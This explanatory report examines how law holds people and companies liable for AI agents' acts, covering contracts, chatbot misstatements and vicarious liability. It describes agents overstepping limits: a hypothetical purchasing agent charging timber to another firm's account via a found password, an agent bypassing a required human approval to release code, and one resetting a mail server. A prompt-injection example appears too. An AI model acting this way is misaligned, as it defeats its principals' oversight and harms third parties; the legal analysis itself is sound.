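# How Law and Companies Hold AI Agents to Account Through the People Behind Them

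## What does it mean to hold an AI agent to account through a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human direction at each step. Agents now book travel, write software, answer customers and order from suppliers. When an agent causes harm, nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison, so courts, regulators and injured people have to work through the people and companies around it: those who built it, those who set it to work, and those whose computers, websites and payment services it uses.

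### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. An agent combines a language model, which does the planning, with tools, which are software that lets the model search the web, change a database or fill in an order form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The model picks a step, a tool executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks the next step.

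Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the ability to cope with uncertain outcomes along the way and to delegate tasks to other agents. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), found no agreed definition and instead identified three features that matter for liability. The first is autonomy, or how far the system runs between instruction and result without a person approving the steps. The second is planning. An agent splits a goal into parts and tries a different route when the first one fails, which is also how it ends up doing things nobody asked for. The third is the power to act. The range of tools an agent has largely determines how much damage a malfunction can do.

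An agent's power to act changes who is closest to the harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when a human acts on their output, for example by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. The person who read the chatbot's output and acted on it is the natural defendant. With an agent, the nearest human may have typed one general instruction days earlier.

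### Why an agent cannot be a defendant

A defendant needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. The Solicitors Journal gives the usual account: in most jurisdictions, only a legal person can owe duties, be sued, pay damages or have legally relevant intent. Human beings are legal persons, and statutes make companies legal persons too, though they have no body or mind. A company has a registered name, an address for court papers, and its own property that a court can seize. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that firms must register with a state before they can sue and be sued in its courts, and that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes an AI system as property under current law, with no rights, no duties and therefore no direct liability.

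Even if a court ignored all this and entered judgment against an agent, it would have nothing to take from the agent. Fines and prison terms work because they take something away from the person who receives them. The money an agent spends belongs to somebody else, and the agent has no liberty to lose. If the court ordered the agent deleted, whoever held the files could start an identical copy the same afternoon.

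Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an essay critical of these laws, adds Tennessee to the states that have enacted them and counts bills in twelve states since 2022. According to the essay, human accountability for harm is one of the main motives, alongside religious belief and child safety. Some scholars would instead give agents limited legal personality and assets of their own, but no agent has that status today.

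So responsibility has to move from the agent to a person. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an act or statement as that of a particular human being or company. The hard part is usually deciding which human being or company that should be.

### The people around an agent

Suppose the office manager of an eight-person firm that makes kitchen furniture subscribes to a purchasing agent and tells it to keep the workshop stocked with hinges, screws and varnish for under $600 a week. She gives it the firm's login to a hardware wholesaler and the company card number. The agent runs on a model the firm does not own. Each time the agent has to decide something, its software sends the model's provider a request, along with a key that identifies the paying account. On Mondays the manager looks through what the agent has bought.

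One weekend the wholesaler's site rejects an order because the firm has reached its credit limit. The agent looks for another way to place the order. It finds a login for another customer, a joinery, in an old shared spreadsheet and charges $9,000 of timber to the joinery's account.

The story is invented, but the behavior is plausible. A participant in IMDA's working group described a real agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. While he was off work in another time zone, the agent found a workaround and released the fix without his approval.

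In the furniture story, the *developer* is the company that trained the model and, if different, the company that built the purchasing product. The furniture firm is the *operator*, since it put the agent to work and set its task and permissions. Some laws call this role the "deployer". The firm is also the *principal*, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. The office manager is the *user*. The joinery is the injured third party, which agreed to nothing and may never have heard of the agent or the firm. The *intermediaries* are the companies whose services the agent needs in order to act, in this case the model provider, the wholesaler's website, the card network, the bank, and whichever company hosts the agent's software.

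IMDA uses a more detailed division of seven groups, with separate groups for companies that supply tools, companies that run platforms for building agents, and companies that assemble the finished systems. It also warns that one organization can have several roles at once. A model developer that sells its own shopping agent to consumers is both a developer and an intermediary. The wholesaler is also an intermediary, and it will become a victim if the joinery refuses to pay.

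These parties differ in what they know and what they can control. IMDA notes that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's underlying behavior but have little insight into how customers will use it, while those further down the chain know the use but cannot easily change the behavior. The furniture firm could not make the model less ready to work around an obstacle, and the developer did not know the spreadsheet existed. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the digital edition of the same research agenda, puts considerable weight on the operator in its companion report on agents. Once an agent runs outside the developer's own environment, the operator decides in practice what it can reach. If the furniture firm had given the agent access only to the wholesaler's site, the agent could not have reached the spreadsheet.

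### Liability and withdrawal of service

The joinery might want two very different things: somebody to cover the $9,000, and the agent out of its account.

Liability serves the first aim. After the harm, the joinery looks for a legal person who must pay. It has to show what the agent did, connect that to a person, and prove that the law makes that person answerable. This can take years. IMDA's working group agreed that the reasons for having liability are to hold those at fault to account, compensate victims, and deter careless conduct. The group weighed these against the wish to encourage innovation. Deterrence makes liability matter before anything has gone wrong, because a firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to set a spending cap and to check the orders daily instead of on Mondays.

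Intermediaries can serve the second aim without a lawsuit. The wholesaler can lock the login, the model provider can cancel the key, and the bank can decline the card. Any of these steps could take minutes, and they work because an agent depends on other people's services at almost every step. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, stress that agents need resources such as money and computing power to accomplish their goals, and that an AI cannot run at all without computing power. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do.

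An intermediary does not always need to know who is behind an agent to block it. The model provider may see only a key with an odd pattern of requests, and the wholesaler may see only a login buying timber at three in the morning. Chan and colleagues note that some online services can trace activity only to a pseudonymous user, not to a specific legal person. This makes a lawsuit much harder but hardly affects a service's ability to lock the account.

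Withdrawing access also has weaknesses. It compensates nobody, so the joinery still has a bill for timber it never ordered. It may not last, since an operator whose key has stopped working can open another account or switch to another provider. It can also penalize the wrong party, because an intermediary acting on a suspicious pattern has heard no evidence from the other side. Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer's further permission, so an agent built on such a model may have no provider's key to cancel, though it still needs a computer to run on.

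In practice, the two forms of enforcement depend on each other. The joinery will probably find the furniture firm through the wholesaler's login records and the bank's customer file. Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's license plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. The identity need not be public, as long as authorized parties can look it up when legal action requires it. Intermediaries are also companies with addresses and assets, so a court or regulator that cannot reach the operator may still be able to give orders to the bank.

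### What makes a principal responsible

Naming a principal is not enough. Arbel and colleagues write that "Principals may be out of jurisdiction, dead, judgment-proof, or difficult to locate." An injured person therefore needs a principal who can be found, can be brought before a court, and can pay. The principal should also be able to stop the agent, because compensation for past harm doesn't prevent more of it. A principal who meets all four conditions is a *responsible principal*.

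The furniture firm is easy to find because its name is on the card and on its account with the wholesaler. Other principals will be harder to find. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later two FBI agents come to the door because the network has been using a defense contractor's connection. By then some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the routing. Arbel and colleagues expect people to make such tracing harder on purpose, because anyone who uses agents risks liability and starting a new copy of a model is much easier than stealing a human identity.

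Even after a claimant finds the person behind an agent, a court needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that person, and a practical way to enforce its orders. If the furniture firm were a website run from a country that does not enforce foreign judgments, the joinery might know the owner's name and address but still have nowhere useful to sue.

The third condition is that the operator has enough money to pay for the damage. Lawyers call a defendant with nothing worth seizing "judgment-proof." Agents make this problem worse because the damage they can do depends on their tools and permissions, not on what their operator owns. For example, a one-person company with $200 in the bank can run an agent that loses other people $1 million.

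An office manager who holds the subscription password can probably stop an agent easily, but this is harder when agents run for weeks. *Singapore Consensus 2026* considers agents that outlive the user session that authorized them, and calls for clear policies on whether their credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval. Control also affects whether a principal should be liable at all. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions that they could not foresee or had no power to avoid, and that instructions to agents are becoming more general, giving the example "go make $1 million". Someone who gives an instruction like that authorizes many actions without foreseeing most of them.

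These conditions can fail separately, and the victim loses something different in each case. A bankrupt operator whom a court can reach will not pay the joinery but can still obey an order to shut the agent down. An anonymous operator with a fortune in cryptocurrency could pay and shut the agent down, but nobody knows whom to ask.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding a principal to account is not enough, even if the principal meets every condition. They compare the situation to a supermarket employee going on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse, they argue, if the law could hold only the supermarket liable, because the employee knew what was coming and could have prevented it without any effort. On this view, people who run agents often cannot predict what the agents will do, and checking every decision would use up the savings that made the agent worth having. *Regulating Agentic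 Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes an article by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who are less worried. They argue that the technical systems around AI agents already constrain them in ways arguably stronger than the legal discipline that human agents face. The supermarket comparison identifies a real gap in what principals can know. But sanctions on the agent itself require an agent that has something to lose, and for now the people who can lose money are also the ones who can set the spending cap.

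### If no such person exists

The *ownerless agent*, which runs with no identifiable person or company in control of it, is at the far end. The Law Commission of England and Wales, an official law reform body, warned in July 2025 of situations in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm an AI system causes, as PPC Land reported in *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that schemes depending on an owner or guardian "collapse entirely" where no identifiable human sponsor exists.

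*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a classification from a group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that borrows from medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Pomeranians, such as a city's advice chatbot, are low-risk and clearly owned. Pit bulls, such as a system that ranks emergency-room patients, are dangerous but have an owner whom the law can regulate. People mostly tolerate foxes, such as freely copied models that give bad coding advice. Wolves are both dangerous and unowned. Farrar offers the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one version of the wolf scenario, though it is a slightly odd fit because those agents had a known owner.

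We can therefore test each link between an agent and the law by asking whether it would still work if no responsible principal existed. Suppose the furniture firm has dissolved and the manager has moved away, but the agent keeps ordering hinges because its subscription has months to run and nobody has canceled the card. The joinery has no one to sue, but the model provider can still cancel the agent's access key and the bank can still block the card.

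Yet the agent has that key and that card only because a real firm once signed up for them. A link may require a person to open an account but not to close it. Such a link can catch an agent whose owner has disappeared. It is much less effective against an agent that never went through the sign-up, like the one in the furniture story, which got into the joinery's account with a password from a spreadsheet.

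## Is a person bound by what an agent says and agrees to?

When the furniture firm's purchasing agent orders $480 of hinges on a Saturday night, the firm owes the wholesaler $480, even though nobody at the firm will see the order until Monday. Under contract law, people were bound by deals they made through machines long before language models existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. The customer accepts by putting the money in, and the owner does not need to know that the customer exists.

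### The American statutes on electronic agents

Two American statutes apply the same idea to computers. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. The definition is broad enough to cover both a web order form and an AI agent. Under the Act, an electronic agent is a tool, not a *legal agent*, which is a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control.

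The central rule is in section 14. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, which enacts the section in that state, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form a contract, for example when a shopper clicks a button that she has reason to know will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

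A contract normally requires each side to intend to be bound, and nobody at the furniture firm had any intention about these particular hinges. According to UETA's official comments, the intention comes from programming and using the machine. On that view, the office manager supplied it when she gave the agent a login, a card number and a task. The rule is also practical. If the lack of human review could undo a contract, the firm could wait to see which of its agent's purchases turned out well and disown the rest, and no sensible wholesaler would accept an automated order.

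UETA's comments also anticipate AI programs that act autonomously, not just automatically, and leave courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) covers interstate and foreign commerce, including in New York. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Congress did not define when an action is attributable. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, which a party may prove in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The two statutes therefore stop people from escaping a contract merely because software made it, but they leave courts to decide whether the software's action is attributable to a particular person.

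### False statements by chatbots and search engines

The best-known case about a company's chatbot concerned a statement, not an agreement. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused the refund, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

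In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives," including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission." The wording about a separate entity is his description of the argument, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline.

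Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. He calculated that bereavement tickets would have cost C$979.48 and awarded the difference between that and the fare paid, C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. Rivers therefore did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding promise, though the damages matched what Moffatt would have received if it had. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never put the relevant part in evidence, so a company that did might have a stronger defence.

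A German appeal court has since rejected a fuller version of the autonomy defense. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose two managing doctors are known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick." In April 2025 the company's chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not, and gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human decided its answers, and that its training material had been accurate.

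In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the false answers Aesthetify's chatbot gave about its doctors were the company's own commercial conduct. The court relied on Aesthetify's response to the complaint. The company had added an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the false answers, so it could evidently control what the chatbot told people. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this ruling and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static web pages. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final.

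Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are a harder case because Google is summarizing other people's pages. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, a Munich regional court considered an overview that appeared when someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam," which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview described the publisher as a scam, citing subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had mixed in information about unrelated companies, which none of the linked pages connected with the publisher.

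Google argued that it was only displaying third parties' information and so was liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. The court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the system, it alone could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with the linked pages. It did not matter that users could check the links themselves. The court also noted that if Google were not liable, the publisher could not sue the linked websites instead, because they had never made the claim. The court issued an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

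Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds German courts converging on the Munich result, but this overstates their agreement on search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling of June 1 that went the other way on trademark and unfair-competition claims. The Berlin court thought users understood an overview as a summary of other websites and declined to treat it as the search company's own commercial communication. The case for attributing the AI's statements to the company is stronger in *Aesthetify*, where the statements were about the company itself and it knew the truth.

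### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

When one side enters a contract by mistake, courts usually ask what the other side knew. That question is hard to answer when programs acted for both sides. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders that kept its market liquid. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges, and soon few orders were left on its own. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might not be able to repay their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a default of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few orders to work from. The default was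 about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that the contracts were valid even though no person had known about them in advance. They judged B2C2's knowledge by what Maxime Boonen, the director who had written most of its program, knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen wanted the program to always have a figure to work with and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would function, not about a term of the contract.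 Quoine was liable for breach of contract. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognized a fundamental error.

The majority based its approach on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges could therefore trace the price back to Boonen's decision. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same situation, and the engineers who trained the model did not set the agent's prices. But the court also considered what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract was made, and at the furniture firm that person would be the office manager.

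### Actual and apparent authority

Human agents have long made deals that their principals did not see. Under agency law, whether such a deal binds the principal depends on the agent's authority, and Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to apply the same test to AI agents.

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. With an AI agent, this could be an instruction, a spending setting, or a habit of letting the agent do something without objecting. An agent has *apparent authority* when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A principal can also *ratify* an unauthorized deal by knowingly keeping the benefits.

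Strictly speaking, these rules are about legal agents, and software cannot be one because it cannot consent to act for anybody. Treating an AI agent purely as a tool might make the firm answerable for every order that leaves its account, whereas under agency law it would not be bound by orders outside both actual and apparent authority. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies would otherwise have a reason to replace employees with software that absolves them of mistakes. The argument is good, but sellers may not like that, as with human agents, a company would not be bound by everything its AI agents do.

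### Four orders

The furniture firm is the easiest example for comparing the two theories and the law of mistake. Its agent has a $600 weekly limit for hinges, screws and varnish. The wholesaler knows the firm's login and card but doesn't know about the limit.

Suppose the manager types "get 40 hinges." The wholesaler sells hinges in boxes of ten for $12, and the agent orders 40 boxes for $480 when she wanted four boxes for $48. Whether the agent had actual authority depends on how a reasonable agent would have understood her, given what it knew about the firm. It probably had actual authority if she usually counts in boxes, but probably didn't if the firm has never bought more than five boxes at a time. The wholesaler can rely on apparent authority either way, because the order looked ordinary and came through the firm's own login.

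The law of mistake is unlikely to help the firm. American courts generally let one mistaken party out of a contract only if the mistake was basic and costly and that party did not bear the risk of it. In addition, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Section 10 of UETA separately lets individuals undo an error they make while dealing with the other side's electronic agent if they had no chance to correct it. That rule does not apply here because the manager made her error in an instruction to her own firm's agent, so the firm owes $480.

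When there is a price error, the seller may be the one who wants to cancel. Suppose the wholesaler means to charge $48 for a tin of varnish, but its site shows $4.80 and the agent orders 100 tins for $480. Varnish is on the agent's list and the total is within the limit, so the agent has both kinds of authority. The only issue is whether the wholesaler can cancel a sale that would cost it $4,320. Courts will not usually let a buyer enforce a price that the buyer knew was an error. In *Digilandmall*, an earlier Singapore case that the *Quoine* judges discussed at length, the buyers lost after ordering commercial laser printers for S$66 each when the real price was S$3,854.

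But nobody at the furniture firm saw the varnish price. Under *Quoine*, the firm would probably keep its bargain unless the manager had told the agent to look for pricing errors, or had found out about this one and let the order go ahead. An American court could ask more broadly whether the firm had reason to know of the error. The agent's records might include a note that $4.80 is probably a typo, and a human legal agent's knowledge normally counts as the principal's. *Quoine* does not settle whether the note should count too, because B2C2's program could not notice anything. If it does not count, firms will profit from agents that spot other people's errors and never report them to a human.

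Now suppose the agent orders $2,400 of oak worktops. It has no actual authority to do so, because the order is four times the limit and worktops were never on the list. But a wholesaler would not be surprised to see a kitchen-furniture maker buy worktops, and the firm supplied the login and card that made the order look genuine. The firm therefore probably owes the $2,400 under apparent authority. Pleading mistake would not help the firm, because the wholesaler had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

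If the firm had told the wholesaler about the $600 limit, it could refuse the worktops, unless the manager saw them on Monday and had them installed in a customer's kitchen, which would ratify the purchase. If the firm did refuse, the wholesaler would be worse off than if a human agent had placed the order. A person who claims authority he does not have must usually compensate the other side himself, but an AI agent has no assets to do so with.

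These rules also protect the joinery whose login the agent found in a spreadsheet, because the joinery neither gave the agent permission nor led the wholesaler to believe that it had. The joinery does not owe the $9,000 for the timber unless its account terms make it responsible for any use of its password. Whether the furniture firm must pay for what its agent did depends on the law on wrongs outside contract.

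An agent can also mistake text on a web page for instructions, which security researchers call "prompt injection." Suppose the agent visits a new supplier's site to buy $120 of screws. The page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI systems to add a $350 protection plan, and the agent adds it. The $470 total is under the limit, but an instruction to keep the workshop stocked hardly covers a protection plan, so the agent's actual authority to buy it is doubtful.

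The rest depends on who wrote the text. If the supplier wrote it, the supplier cannot reasonably believe that the agent had authority, because it created that appearance itself. The firm can also cancel because the supplier caused the mistake, and it may have a claim for fraud. If a stranger hid the text in a customer review, the supplier has done nothing wrong and sees a normal order. The *Quoine* majority considered a very similar situation, in which one party accepts an offer because of a third party's lie and the party making the offer doesn't know about the lie. The contract stands, so the firm would owe $350, though it could pursue the author of the review if it could find them. It might also dispute the card payment, under separate rules.

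Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled whether a consumer who shops through an agent has received notice of a seller's terms, or agreed to them, when only the agent has seen them. Section 14 of UETA makes it hard to argue that no contract exists, but the consumer could still argue that a particular term was never part of the contract.

### The Roman peculium

Roman law faced a related problem with enslaved people, who had no legal personality. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund or property to manage, and the slave could trade with outsiders. *Operational Agency* explains that the master's liability depended on what he had authorized. A creditor could recover the whole debt from the master if he had directly ordered the transaction, but no more than the value of the peculium if the slave had simply been managing the fund.

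If the furniture firm's $600 were a peculium, the wholesaler could recover at most $600 of the $2,400 for the worktops. Under apparent authority, the firm owes all of it. Roman sellers therefore had reason to check the size of the fund, while today the firm has reason to announce its limit. A firm that wants something like the Roman result could load $600 onto a prepaid card and tell sellers that it will not be responsible for anything more. The card alone would not be enough, because it limits what the agent can pay on the spot but not what the firm can owe.

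### What attribution in contract needs

A seller that wants to enforce an agent's deal has to connect the order to a person, usually through a login, a payment account or a signed agreement. It then needs evidence of what that person did. To prove actual authority, the seller needs a record of the agent's instructions and settings, most of which the operator holds. To prove apparent authority, it can use its own records of past orders and of anything the operator told it. Limits on an agent's authority protect the operator only if sellers can see them before accepting an order, so a spending cap that exists only in the agent's settings gives little protection.

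These rules work only if there is a person behind the agent. Both kinds of authority come from something a principal said or did, and E-SIGN protects an automated contract only if the agent's action is attributable to somebody. If a supplier ships $2,400 of worktops on credit to an agent with no owner, it has no one to bill. Suppliers that take payment in advance may never notice that the owner is missing, so they have little reason to ask who the buyer is.

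## Must a company answer for an agent's wrongs as it does for an employee's?

Suppose a human buyer at the furniture firm had found the joinery's password and charged $9,000 of timber to its account. The joinery could probably make the firm pay, even if the office manager had done nothing wrong. Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer," an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs outside contract) that its employees commit within the scope of their work. Scholars disagree about whether this liability, called vicarious liability, can cover an AI agent that does what the buyer did.

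### How the rule works for people

The standard American statement of an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs is section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the common law that courts often follow. The injured person must show that the wrongdoer was an employee, that the employee committed a tort, and that the tort fell within the scope of employment.

Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that the Restatement counts a legal agent as an employee if the principal has the right to decide how the job gets done, even if the principal rarely uses that right. A company can therefore be liable for a salaried engineer's wrongs even if nobody else there could check the engineer's calculations.

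An independent contractor decides how to do the job, and whoever hires one is not usually liable for the contractor's torts. If the furniture firm's own driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the firm, but if the driver works for a courier company the firm hired, the cyclist has to sue the courier company. Exceptions apply to unusually dangerous work and to certain duties that the law does not let anyone delegate. The firm may also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing the contractor.

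The employer is liable for the employee's tort, so if the driver did nothing wrong, the firm owes nothing. The driver also remains personally liable, so the cyclist can sue both.

Under section 7.07, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. An English judge in 1834 called this "a frolic of his own." Disobedience alone does not take an employee outside the scope. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had to pay after its driver blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, lists decisions that made employers pay for employees'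 deliberate lies to customers and for a customer's injury when a worker slammed down trays during an argument.

An employer should pay for its employees' wrongs even when it did nothing wrong itself, because it chose to do business through other people and keeps the profits. It also usually has more money or insurance than its employees, and it can change how they work. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to his ship turned some valves on the wall of a dry dock, which flooded the dock and damaged the ship. He wasn't trying to help anybody, but the government, his employer, still had to pay the dock's owner. The court reasoned that an enterprise should bear the cost of accidents characteristic of its activities.

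All these reasons apply to the furniture firm's AI agent. The firm saves a human buyer's salary, decides what the agent can access, and can switch it off. But the rule is hard to apply to the agent because its elements are defined for work done by a person.

### Can software be an employee?

According to the Restatement, an AI agent can't be an employee. An employee must be a legal agent, and a legal agent must be a human being, an organization, a government or some other entity with legal capacity. An official comment adds that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the Restatement qualifies its position with the words "at present." The Restatement also cites only one article in support and leaves out earlier scholarship that disagreed.

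Consent is another obstacle. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that people simply build software and launch it. But very little is needed to show consent, since Chang reads the Restatement as accepting performance of the requested service in place of a spoken agreement. An assistant who is handed a parcel and sets off with it has consented, and the purchasing agent did much the same when it started ordering hinges. The objection is that performance counts because the assistant could have refused or resigned, which the software could not. The requirement of legal capacity is harder to meet, because the agent's behavior cannot establish it, however generously it is read.

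If an AI agent is only a tool, its operator may be bound by more of its contracts than under agency law, but may have less liability in tort. Somebody injured by a company's tool usually has to prove that a person was careless or that the product was defective, whereas somebody injured by an employee does not have to prove that the employer was at fault. A firm that replaced its human buyer with software could therefore have less liability for the same work. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

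Even if a court accepted that software could be a legal agent, it would still have to decide whether the agent was more like an employee or an independent contractor. The furniture firm can cap the agent's spending, choose which sites it visits, review every order and turn it off. Most employers have less control than that over their staff. But the firm cannot see or change how the model reasons. Chang considers the same problem in software used for hiring and argues that customers keep enough control if they can end the contract, reconfigure features, audit results and override individual decisions.

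Matthew Oliver, a philosopher whom Kolt quotes, warns that if liability depends on control, operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. The Restatement partly deals with this, since a firm that never checks its agent's orders still has the right to check them. But the Restatement's approach would not help against a firm that deliberately bought an agent with no settings to adjust.

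Cheong and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that nobody knows who the employer would be. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that wrote the surrounding software, and the user. Each controls a part that the others may not be able to see.

Human working arrangements are often just as complicated, though, and courts can handle them. They regularly decide whether a temporary worker's employer was the staffing agency or its client, and Kolt sets out existing rules for agents who appoint subagents or serve several principals at once. In the joinery's case, the furniture firm would argue that the company that sold the purchasing agent was an independent contractor and that the agent was the seller's worker. The seller would reply that the firm set the task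 and supplied the login. The joinery would still have a company to sue if a court accepted only one of these arguments, so its main worry is that a court might accept both.

### Can software commit a tort?

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee commits a tort. Only a legal person can owe a duty of care, so on a strict view an AI agent cannot breach one, and the employer has nothing to answer for. This may be the most serious obstacle, since it would remain even if everyone agreed on who the employer was.

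A court could still hold a company liable for an AI agent's act by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. That would be new law, but it would keep the substance of the old rule. Cheong and colleagues name Anat Lior and Cullen O'Keefe among the scholars who have proposed respondeat superior for AI, particularly for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

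How well the comparison works depends on the tort. In negligence, the court compares what somebody did with what a reasonable person would have done, so it does not need to find any state of mind. But it isn't obvious what the standard should be for software. Under the Restatement, human agents must show the care that is normal in similar circumstances, and more if they have special skills. Kolt thinks a similar rule for AI would sensibly hold specialist agents to a higher standard, but might also discourage well-resourced developers from building them, leaving the work to companies that would do it less safely.

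Cheong and colleagues object that no professional standard exists for AI agents. Surgeons and brokers have licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases. AI agents have benchmarks, which rank models but don't define careful conduct. The lack of a standard will matter in close cases, but it matters less in an incident they describe, in which an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A court could call that careless simply because no competent human administrator would do it.

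Other torts require a state of mind. Conversion, or taking control of someone else's property, requires an intention to deal with the property but not knowledge that doing so is wrong. Fraud requires knowing that a statement is false, or at least not caring whether it is true. When the agent entered the joinery's login, it in effect told the wholesaler that the joinery was buying the timber. Whether this was fraud depends partly on whether the agent knew that was false, or at least did not care whether it was true.

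A court could try to infer intent from the agent's conduct, as courts already do with employees, whose thoughts nobody can observe directly. Here, the agent's order failed because the firm had reached its credit limit. The agent then looked for another way to pay and used another company's login. If a human buyer had done the same, a judge would have little trouble inferring intent.

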